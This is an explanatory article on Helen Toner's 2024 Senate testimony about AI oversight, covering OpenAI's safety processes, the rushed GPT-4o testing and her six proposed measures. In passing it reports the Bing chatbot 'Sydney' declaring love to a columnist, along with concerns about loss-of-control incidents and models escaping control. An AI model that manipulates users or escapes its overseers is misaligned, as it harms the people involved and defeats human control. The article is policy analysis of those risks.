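# Helen Toner's September 2024 Senate testimony on AI oversight

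## The hearing, its witnesses and Toner's position

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to November 2023. On 17 September 2024 she testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". She argued that AI companies' own safeguards fail under commercial pressure, and that Congress should pass six modest measures now, without waiting to learn when AI will match human abilities.

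### The subcommittee and its earlier hearings

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law deals with legal questions about technology and social media, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new inventions. In 2023 and 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the minority party's senior member. The September 2024 hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.

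Company leaders had been prominent at the earlier hearings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at the first, in May 2023, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a rival developer, testified at the second, and Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia testified at the third. The fourth hearing was about journalism and the fifth was about election deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video of real people).

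Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings and argues that the technology industry dominated them. The witness list supports this only in part. Of the 17 people who testified before Toner's panel did, Leach classes ten, a modest majority, as technology industry, and two of those ten (Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio) are professors also classed as academia. Leach's better evidence is that senators repeated what witnesses had told them. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped one day to help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

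By September 2024 the subcommittee's leaders wanted a different kind of witness. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Hawley remarks that the executives who had testified before "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". Hawley thought the new panel had less reason to be overly positive. Altman had once promised Blumenthal, in the senator's office, all kinds of safeguards, including "red teams", people who attack a system to find its flaws. Now Blumenthal saw a gold rush in which companies were cutting corners.

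### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The two senators also had a proposal of their own, and the witnesses kept coming back to it. It was an outline for a US AI law, which Senator Blumenthal's office published in five points:

1. Companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models (the outline gives GPT-4 as an example), or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To get a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them.
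2. AI companies would be liable for harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations. The oversight body could enforce this, and so could injured people, by suing. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also directly prohibit some existing harms, among them sexual deepfakes of real people.
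3. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
4. Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and would give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, providers would watermark deepfakes, and a public database would record serious incidents.
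5. Companies that use AI for high-stakes decisions would have to tell the people affected and offer them review by a human. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The framework was an outline, and the hard drafting was still to be done. Blumenthal told the hearing that legislative text would be ready "very, very shortly", but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The two senators later brought forward a bill on federal oversight of the most advanced systems, which PYMNTS described as running counter to the White House's preference for minimal regulation. They no longer lead the subcommittee. In *Written Testimony* for a hearing in May 2026, Lanier (2026) addressed Marsha Blackburn as chair and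 Amy Klobuchar as ranking member, both of whom had questioned the 2024 panel.

Toner commended the framework but asked for milder measures. In her written testimony, she proposed licensing only for auditors, the outside firms that would check developers' claims. She did not ask Congress to license the developers themselves, which is the framework's first point. Of her fellow witnesses, David Evan Harris asked for developer licensing and William Saunders backed the independent oversight body.

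### Toner and the OpenAI board

By the time of the hearing, Toner had worked on AI policy for eight years, focusing on national security, US-China competition and AI safety. According to Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, she lived first in San Francisco and later in Beijing. In 2019 she came to Washington, where she helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. She was its director of strategy and foundational research grants. Alongside that job, she served for two and a half years on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI.

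On Friday 17 November 2023 that board removed Altman as chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported that the stated reason was a review's finding that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. OpenAI rehired Altman within days, and Toner left the board.

She testified about these events in May 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her account that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, and that this was part of a broader pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach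 claims*, described those claims as concerning a breach of the nonprofit's charitable trust, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had good reason to remove Altman.

Toner was guarded at the Senate hearing and disclosed little. She told Hawley that she would answer as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations". When Blumenthal asked about the basis for a line in her testimony about fragile safeguards at OpenAI, she kept to incidents that the press had already reported. Her board seat gave her judgement of those reports more weight, because she could say that the dynamics she had witnessed were similar to what the other witnesses were describing.

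She also said that her views were her own and did not represent any organisation. On licensing, at least, there was some difference between her views and CSET's. In its note on the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, CSET cited its executive director's June 2023 testimony to a House committee that the country might need a new agency to check how AI is used and to license AI software.

### The other three witnesses

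William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI researching ways for humans to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. He said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing and could not on its own make responsible decisions about human-level AI.

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist who specialises in AI ethics and has worked at Microsoft and Google. She helped introduce "model cards", documents that state a model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups of people. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) argued that technology companies reward staff for launching products and not for foreseeing harm, so basic research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour isn't done.

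David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, then taught at the University of California, Berkeley. He told the senators that "voluntary self-regulation does not work" because when one company restrains itself, a less responsible competitor fills the gap.

Hawley's picture of witnesses with little to gain only loosely describes this panel. Mitchell was still chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. She testified in a personal capacity, but Harris used part of the session to criticise Hugging Face for hosting copies of an image generator whose training data included child sexual abuse material. People who have left a company may also judge it harshly, and nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta was on the panel to respond. In the witnesses' favour, the four had inside experience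 of OpenAI, Google and Meta between them, and their concerns differed. Harris had worked on deepfakes and bias, and Saunders on keeping control of very capable systems, yet they described much the same incentives.

### What Toner meant by AGI

Toner centered her testimony on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined in writing as "AI that is roughly as smart as a human" and in her spoken remarks as "roughly as smart or capable". She warned that the term is highly contested and that experts disagree about what would count. On the same panel, Saunders instead used OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is based on job performance rather than intelligence. Mitchell, who evaluates AI systems for a living, said she did not know what human-level intelligence in an AI system would mean and would rather see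 developers build models for specific tasks.

Toner responded that lawmakers do not need a perfect definition of AGI. What matters, she wrote, is that companies are spending billions of dollars and employing thousands of very able people to build machines that can do more and more of what only humans could do before, and that they seem to be succeeding. This description is enough for her six policy proposals, since none of them depends on an official finding that AGI has arrived. It works less well for statements about when insiders expect AGI, because two engineers who give different dates may have different machines in mind.

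Toner opened by saying that people outside AI companies tend to treat talk of AGI as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy". She said the companies themselves consider it "an entirely serious goal", and that many of their staff expect to reach it within 10 or 20 years, some much sooner. She named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as companies that explicitly aim to build AGI.

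She offered no survey to support this claim. Her evidence was her time on the board, her contacts in the industry and quotations from its leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Saunders, who had resigned over how OpenAI was preparing for AGI, supported her from direct experience. Blumenthal had called AGI "very far from science fiction" before Toner spoke, so he did not fit her description of complacent policymakers. But Leach's study does take the dismissive view she described, presenting AGI as a goal sustained by hype. Toner could answer that her claim was about what engineers expect, and that they may sincerely expect to build AGI even if their company also uses it in marketing.

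### The argument in four steps

Toner began her written testimony by saying that the people who expect to build AGI also believe that doing so could be incredibly dangerous. At a minimum, machines smarter than humans in important ways would transform society and could do huge harm in the wrong hands. Many chief executives and respected experts go further and think that humans may be unable to control such machines. Some fear literal extinction, while others fear that people will gradually hand decisions over to machines until humans no longer control their own future. Toner did not try to choose between these outcomes. She relied on the builders' own assessment, so she gave little independent reason for alarm to readers who think the builders are exaggerating.

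Toner argued that self-governance, in which a company sets, applies and polices its own safety rules without outside enforcement, is too weak to ensure safety. Her years on the OpenAI board matter most for this part of her argument. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how capable or risky an AI system is. The methods for making systems behave are "bandaids", in her word, and will probably stop working as the systems get smarter. The companies also need enormous sums for data centres and compete fiercely for investors and staff. They have strong reasons to hurry and no agreed standard for how much testing is enough. In some of them, she wrote, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done: "Imagine if rocket launches were planned the same way."

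Toner said she did not know when smarter-than-human AI will arrive or how hard it will be to control. AI companies often say that regulation is premature because the science of safety is young. She replied that the state of the science had not stopped them from building ever more capable systems and releasing them to hundreds of millions of people. She saw no basis for assuming, as a "wait and see" policy does, that there is time to wait.

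Finally, Toner proposed six measures that she called "light-touch", covering disclosure by developers, research funding, independent audits, whistleblower protection, technical hiring in government and clearer liability. She said they would help with the harms AI already causes, so they would be useful even if AGI took decades. They would also help the government see changes coming and tighten its oversight later if needed. She thought the worry that regulation would hand the lead to China was much weaker than it first appears, partly because well-aimed rules need not slow American companies down.

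Someone who agrees that the stakes are high and the timing unknown can still dispute her conclusion by showing either that company safeguards hold when money is at stake or that the six measures would have greater drawbacks than she said.

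## Why Toner said company safeguards give way

### How a launch date comes to decide the safety work

Toner's explanation starts with the lack of a reliable way to measure capability and risk. An engineer who load-tests a bridge knows what weight it has to carry, but a team testing a new language model has no such figure. If the team wants two more weeks of testing and a manager wants to launch on Monday, neither can prove whether the extra time is needed.

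Managers can see the risks of delay much more easily than the risks of skipping a safety test. A company that looks slow may lose customers, investors and its best researchers to a rival, while the harm from a skipped test is unknown and may fall on somebody outside the company. The company then does only as much safety work as can be "crammed in" before the launch date. Toner wrote that this pressure affects even "companies that are trying hard to do the right thing", and she accused nobody of bad faith.

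OpenAI had a written safety bar in 2024, but it depended on how well the company tested its models. The bar was part of its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they need. In a statement of its practices that year, OpenAI promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" under the framework until safeguards had brought the score back down. If testers had too little time, they could miss a dangerous capability and rate a model "Medium" when it should have scored higher. Saunders told the senators that he saw a real risk of OpenAI missing dangerous capabilities in this way. Toner returned to the point in her deposition for Musk's lawsuit, which Lopatto (2026) covered as it was shown in court, saying that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry".

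### Microsoft's test in India

Toner first cited the deployment safety board when giving Blumenthal examples of guardrails that failed "when money is on the line". The board was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve releases of OpenAI models in either company's products. Toner said that in the board's early days, Microsoft was planning a very big launch and released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

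Parts of this episode were public well before the hearing. Users in India seem to have encountered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, months before it became notorious for declaring its love to a New York Times columnist, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". The claim about the safety board came out in June 2024, in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft ran the 2022 test without the board's approval. By his account, the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor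 of the safety board had approved the first real release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

Despite the earlier denial, Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. The article also says that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board with Toner, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman.

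Toner had the central fact right, though it proves something narrower than she suggested. Microsoft bypassed the board, and OpenAI seems to have been the more cautious partner. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report to the same effect. The release also did no great harm. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, raised the episode when she testified in the Musk case in 2026, and CryptoRank reports that her concern was the precedent, since the model itself posed no major risk. The safeguard failed because it wasn't enforced. The immature science of measurement had little to do with it, because anyone can check whether a board has approved a release. On Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, ignored the rule and faced no consequences.

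### One week to test GPT-4o

Toner's other example happened after she left the board, so she knew of it as an outsider. In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, one day before a Google event. Toner said OpenAI knew the event might upstage its launch. Staff had complained that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

The details come from a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that safety team members felt pressed to rush the tests for catastrophic risk. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers squeezed the first big trial of the Preparedness Framework into a single week.

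OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said the team had booked human evaluators in several cities and done dry runs for weeks beforehand, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team member said that a week had been enough, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team had resolved not to do it that way again.

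The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. They disagree about whether a week of testing was enough, and without an accepted standard no outsider can say who is right. That makes GPT-4o a much better illustration of Toner's argument than the India case. The fallback plan counts against her argument, because under it the tests could still have changed what OpenAI released, though not when. The staff also expected the model to pass. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI was either reckless or thought the worries about current models were overblown, and an executive who held the second view would have seen little reason to wait.

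### The preparedness team's missing head

Toner also told Hawley that OpenAI had reassigned the "really respected expert" it had brought in to run the preparedness team. She didn't name him, but he was Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. CNBC reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had moved him to a job on AI reasoning, where the company said he would still work on safety. Toner worried about what the move meant for the team's influence.

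On its own this is weak evidence. Companies move good researchers for many reasons, and the anonymous team member told the Washington Post that the team had the full support of top executives. The case of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more advanced AI, is stronger evidence. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI spread its work among other teams. Saunders, who had worked on that team, said that its leaders and many of its key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed. In response to the departures, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

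### What Toner told Hawley about Altman

Hawley quoted Toner's earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. The transcript from Hendrix shows that she added almost nothing to the accusation. She said that the deployment safety board was one of the processes she had meant, praised the idea behind the Preparedness Framework, and then described how safety teams lose out when the same leaders must also ship products and attract investors. Murati gave stronger evidence on Hawley's question two years later. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board.

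Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 testimony that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, engages outside experts for reviews and audits, improves its behaviour and sets up monitoring. He asked Toner whether that was accurate. She said yes, it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", and then asked how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives drive the decision.

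Toner said the wording of a company's commitment leaves a great deal open. A safety team may help design a product from the start, or it may get the product a couple of weeks before the deadline, with instructions to make it as good as it can. Altman's description would be true of either. Toner said she was not describing any particular incident at OpenAI, but she had heard from people at several companies who wanted outside rules they could point to when under market pressure: "please help us slow down".

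Hawley's last question on the subject was whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said that this depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. She had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong. She did not say that the products of 2024 were dangerous, but she worried about much stronger systems arriving while the same people, under the same pressures, still decided how carefully to test them.

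### Careers, customers and the slowest runner

The other witnesses gave details of pressures that Toner had described only in general terms. Saunders said a release date became fixed when OpenAI started telling customers it would ship by then, and the amount of safety work depended on that choice of date and on office politics. The company also prized what it called "research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

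Mitchell was more concerned with who reaches senior positions. A researcher who prevents a scandal has nothing to show for it, because nobody can prove that the scandal would have happened. "You're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist," she said. People who choose safety work therefore advance more slowly, and fewer of them gain enough seniority to change how the company behaves. At Google she worked around this by creating model cards, which turned ethics into something her colleagues could launch. Harris had met the same attitude at Facebook, where an acquaintance said they avoided teams like his because "you can never show impact".

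Even if the government paid for all the measurement research Toner wanted, some of the weakness she described would remain. Employees at a company with perfect tests for danger would still get no credit in performance reviews for the accidents they prevented.

Harris also repeated a joke that he said circulates in at least two of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear that chases the companies and eats the slowest. A company therefore only needs to point to another that is doing worse on safety. If firms think this way, the worst of them sets the standard for the rest. He gave the example of Facebook, which decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and lost the audience to TikTok. Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win it back with similar videos. Social media is not AI development, though, and Harris's account of general decline had an awkward exception,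 since TikTok had been hiring many of the trust and safety staff whom other companies had laid off.

### Second-hand evidence from one company

Toner chose her examples to make a point, and all of them came from OpenAI or its main partner. A launch that OpenAI had quietly delayed for a month would not have made the news. Much of the material was also hearsay when she used it. Platformer had complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific allegation, and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later confirmed the allegation, but that doesn't answer the broader objection that the critics offered few details. Platformer suggested that agreements with OpenAI stopped them from saying more.

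In May 2024, four months before the testimony, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined OpenAI's board after Altman's return, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept their claims about the company. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the old board did not remove Altman over product safety or the pace of development. They also wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

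The reply makes it harder to treat Altman's removal as a case of financial interests overriding safety, although the testimony about India suggests that safety processes played some part in the directors' distrust. But it does little to answer Toner's general argument, because it came from two directors vouching for the company they oversaw. Readers who doubted that directors can oversee such a company had no way to check their claims.

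### Voluntary promises since the hearing

Later evidence is better because Toner did not select it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that this description was not very fair and that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A former employee told Obsolete that even people inside the company could not tell "what we had promised, if we had done it", or who was responsible.

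In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a more systematic study, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only about half marks. Eleven of the 16 got zero for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

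That ranking suggests that Toner's examples came from one of the more conscientious companies. Campbell conceded in court that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. If so, the industry as a whole may be worse than Toner's testimony implied. But a company can raise a disclosure-based score by publishing its procedures, and the score can't show whether testers had a week or three months to follow them.

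David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care. He mainly criticized the company's habit of releasing a product, watching for problems and then fixing them.

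The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft defending the habit in 2023: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." Real users do find faults that testers miss. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays Robinson's answer that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing with the systems' capabilities. This is close to the condition under which Toner told Hawley she would have serious concerns. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Because Robinson blames the company's culture more than any missing rule, his account supports Toner's diagnosis more than it supports the idea that new legal duties would be enough.

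Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI kept some of GPT-4o's multimedia features out of the first release to continue its safety work. In 2026 it delayed a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), and The News International reported a pause in training. These examples contradict the claim that financial pressure always overrides safety, but Toner's proposals depend only on the weaker claim that a company's restraint is unreliable, because the people who choose it can decide differently at the next launch.

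## The six measures: how each would work and where it stands

Congress has enacted none of the rules for AI developers that Toner proposed. In the two years after she testified, three states passed disclosure laws, the White House negotiated a voluntary deal on audits, and some members of Congress wrote bills that go well beyond what she asked for.

| Toner's measure | Position in December 2026 |
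|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Law in California, New York and Illinois; federal bills pending |
| Research on measurement and safety | A federal testing centre exists; a bill would have it track AI that builds AI |
| Third-party audits | Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Whistleblower protections | Narrow cover in California; no federal AI law |
| Technical expertise in government | Short-term hiring scheme |
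| Clearer liability | Federal bills pending |

### Transparency requirements

Toner wanted developers of high-stakes AI systems to disclose their training data, their tests of capability and safety, how they manage risk, how they use models internally, and what goes wrong in the real world. She also listed "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. She argued that the top companies know far more about the technology than the government does, so lawmakers can't respond to changes they never hear about.

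Companies' internal use of their models was probably the least obvious item on Toner's list in 2024. It matters because a model can be stolen or escape control before anyone outside the company has heard of it. In September 2026, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

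Toner's most concrete suggestion was to write a pending federal rule into statute. Six days before the hearing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed that companies report every quarter on any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would also have had to answer questions about security and the results of red-team tests. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The revocation strengthens Toner's case for a statute, since a president can't revoke one.

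The states acted instead, by requiring disclosure. David Evan Harris had told the hearing that licensing and liability rules would cost a state like California too much to enforce, and disclosure is cheaper. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, uses the same 10^26 computing threshold. Developers above it with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. All developers above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed its own law, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes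 too fast for detailed rules.

SB 53 covers much of Toner's list but leaves out training data, which a separate California law covers. Each company writes its own safety framework and the state holds it to what it wrote, so a company can comply easily by writing an unambitious one. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue of $500 million or more. Someone also has to check whether what the company publishes is true. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance well beyond the state.

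### Research on measurement and safety

A company that discloses every test it runs still tells the government little if the tests are poor. Toner therefore asked Congress to fund research, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other science agencies, on how to measure AI and make it safe. She wrote that deep learning systems are hard to understand but "are not magical".

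Margaret Mitchell explained the gap to the senators by comparing AI development to baking a cake. A baker knows roughly what an extra egg will do, but AI developers don't have similar knowledge about the effects of their training data. She thought federal grants could help, as grants from the defence research agency DARPA had helped machine translation.

This is the least controversial of the six measures and also the slowest. A grant awarded this year won't help with a launch next month, and researchers outside the companies need access to the models they are supposed to measure. Just before the hearing, the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, partly addressed the access problem by reaching agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. In the transcript from Hendrix, Toner calls this excellent in principle but says its success will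 depend on when the testers get access and to what. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, so Congress would have to keep asking the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Several of the 2026 bills would give CAISI much more to do. One of them, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have it track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That would partly provide the neutral measure of progress that Toner said did not exist.

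### Third-party audits

Toner presented audits as a middle way between total secrecy and transparency. A developer has good reasons not to publish its security arrangements or the details of a dangerous capability. But it could show them confidentially to an independent firm, which could confirm that the developer was being truthful and responsible. Toner suggested that Congress require audits for some AI systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors. Without audits, she wrote, lawmakers have to rely on what companies say about themselves.

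In Toner's example of GPT-4o, an auditor inside OpenAI in May 2024 could have established how long the safety tests ran and whether the company followed its own framework. People would still have disagreed about whether a week was long enough. Until the measurement research succeeds, audits can reveal when a company breaks its promises but can't do much about promises that are too weak.

The other difficulty is that if developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict firm may lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies worked on this model before 2008 and gave top grades to mortgage securities that then collapsed. A licence that the government can revoke gives auditors a reason not to be lenient, so the licensing half of Toner's proposal matters as much as the audits.

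The current arrangement has no such licence. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed some with the companies (SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI). By 31 December each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for controlling their models, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

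The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it little to look at and still meet the hiring deadline. The deal creates paying customers for AI audits, which may help the "ecosystem" of auditors that Toner wanted. But it is still self-governance, and the ARI coalition had already told the Senate that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently".

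The closest thing to her proposal is in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that its sponsor has since revised. In the July version, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", with 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right for the largest models, but Toner's version makes more sense if Congress wants to audit hundreds of high-stakes systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine.

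### Whistleblower protections

US law protects many employees who report that their employer is breaking the law. Toner argued that an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. She told Blumenthal that an engineer who sees the company skip a safety test would have to guess whether this was "enough of a financial issue" for the securities regulator to protect them. She concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

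William Saunders said that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company. The agreement also barred them from telling anyone that they had signed it. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after Vox exposed it, but no AI-specific law had forced it to. Saunders asked for protection for people who report suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes, and for a contact point in government where somebody would understand the problem. Mitchell said that a person thinking of speaking out faces a rich company's lawyers alone and may not be able to afford a lawyer.

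The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would address most of this. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned Toner's panel, were among its first co-sponsors. The bill would forbid retaliation against employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal an AI system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category would close the gap Toner described. Workers punished for reporting could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department took too long to decide. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

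The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and it has not become law. In September 2026 the ARI coalition still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Even if the bill passes, employees will have to judge what counts as a specific danger. For example, an employee might be worried to learn that the testers got one week when they wanted three, but that may not qualify.

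California's SB 53 already protects some people who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The main criticism is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, as well as a product engineer who happens to notice that a test result has gone missing. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, though this is much less useful when the problem is the chief executive than when it is a bad manager.

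### Technical expertise in government

Senator Dick Durbin asked the panel how the government could regulate an industry it doesn't understand. In her written answer, Toner recommended speeding up federal hiring and funding the agencies that need technical staff, especially NIST.

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring, and Mitchell mentioned technology companies offering million-dollar packages. Toner thought people gave up too easily because of pay. She knew several talented people who wanted to work for the government but could not get through its hiring process, and others who got in and had to work on extremely old computers. Congress could fix both problems without matching industry salaries. Harris was more worried about pay. He said agencies were relying on people who had already made their money and would come for a few years before returning to industry, and he did not think this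 could last.

In December 2025 the government announced its main new scheme, the US Tech Force, which is meant to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for up to two years. It has the weakness Harris described. Some of the technologists may stay, but a regulator also needs people who remember what a company promised several launches ago. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a proposed requirement for CAISI to check models before release will only be as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools.

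### Clearer liability

If an AI system causes serious damage, it is often unclear whether the developer, the company that built a product on the model or the user should pay. Toner wanted Congress to settle this so that developers and deployers would have a reason to take care. Senator John Kennedy asked her why ordinary tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, wasn't good enough. She said the nearest precedent was liability for insecure software, which many experts consider a failure. Clear liability rules would be flexible, because courts could judge each case on its facts and Congress would not have to foresee every harm.

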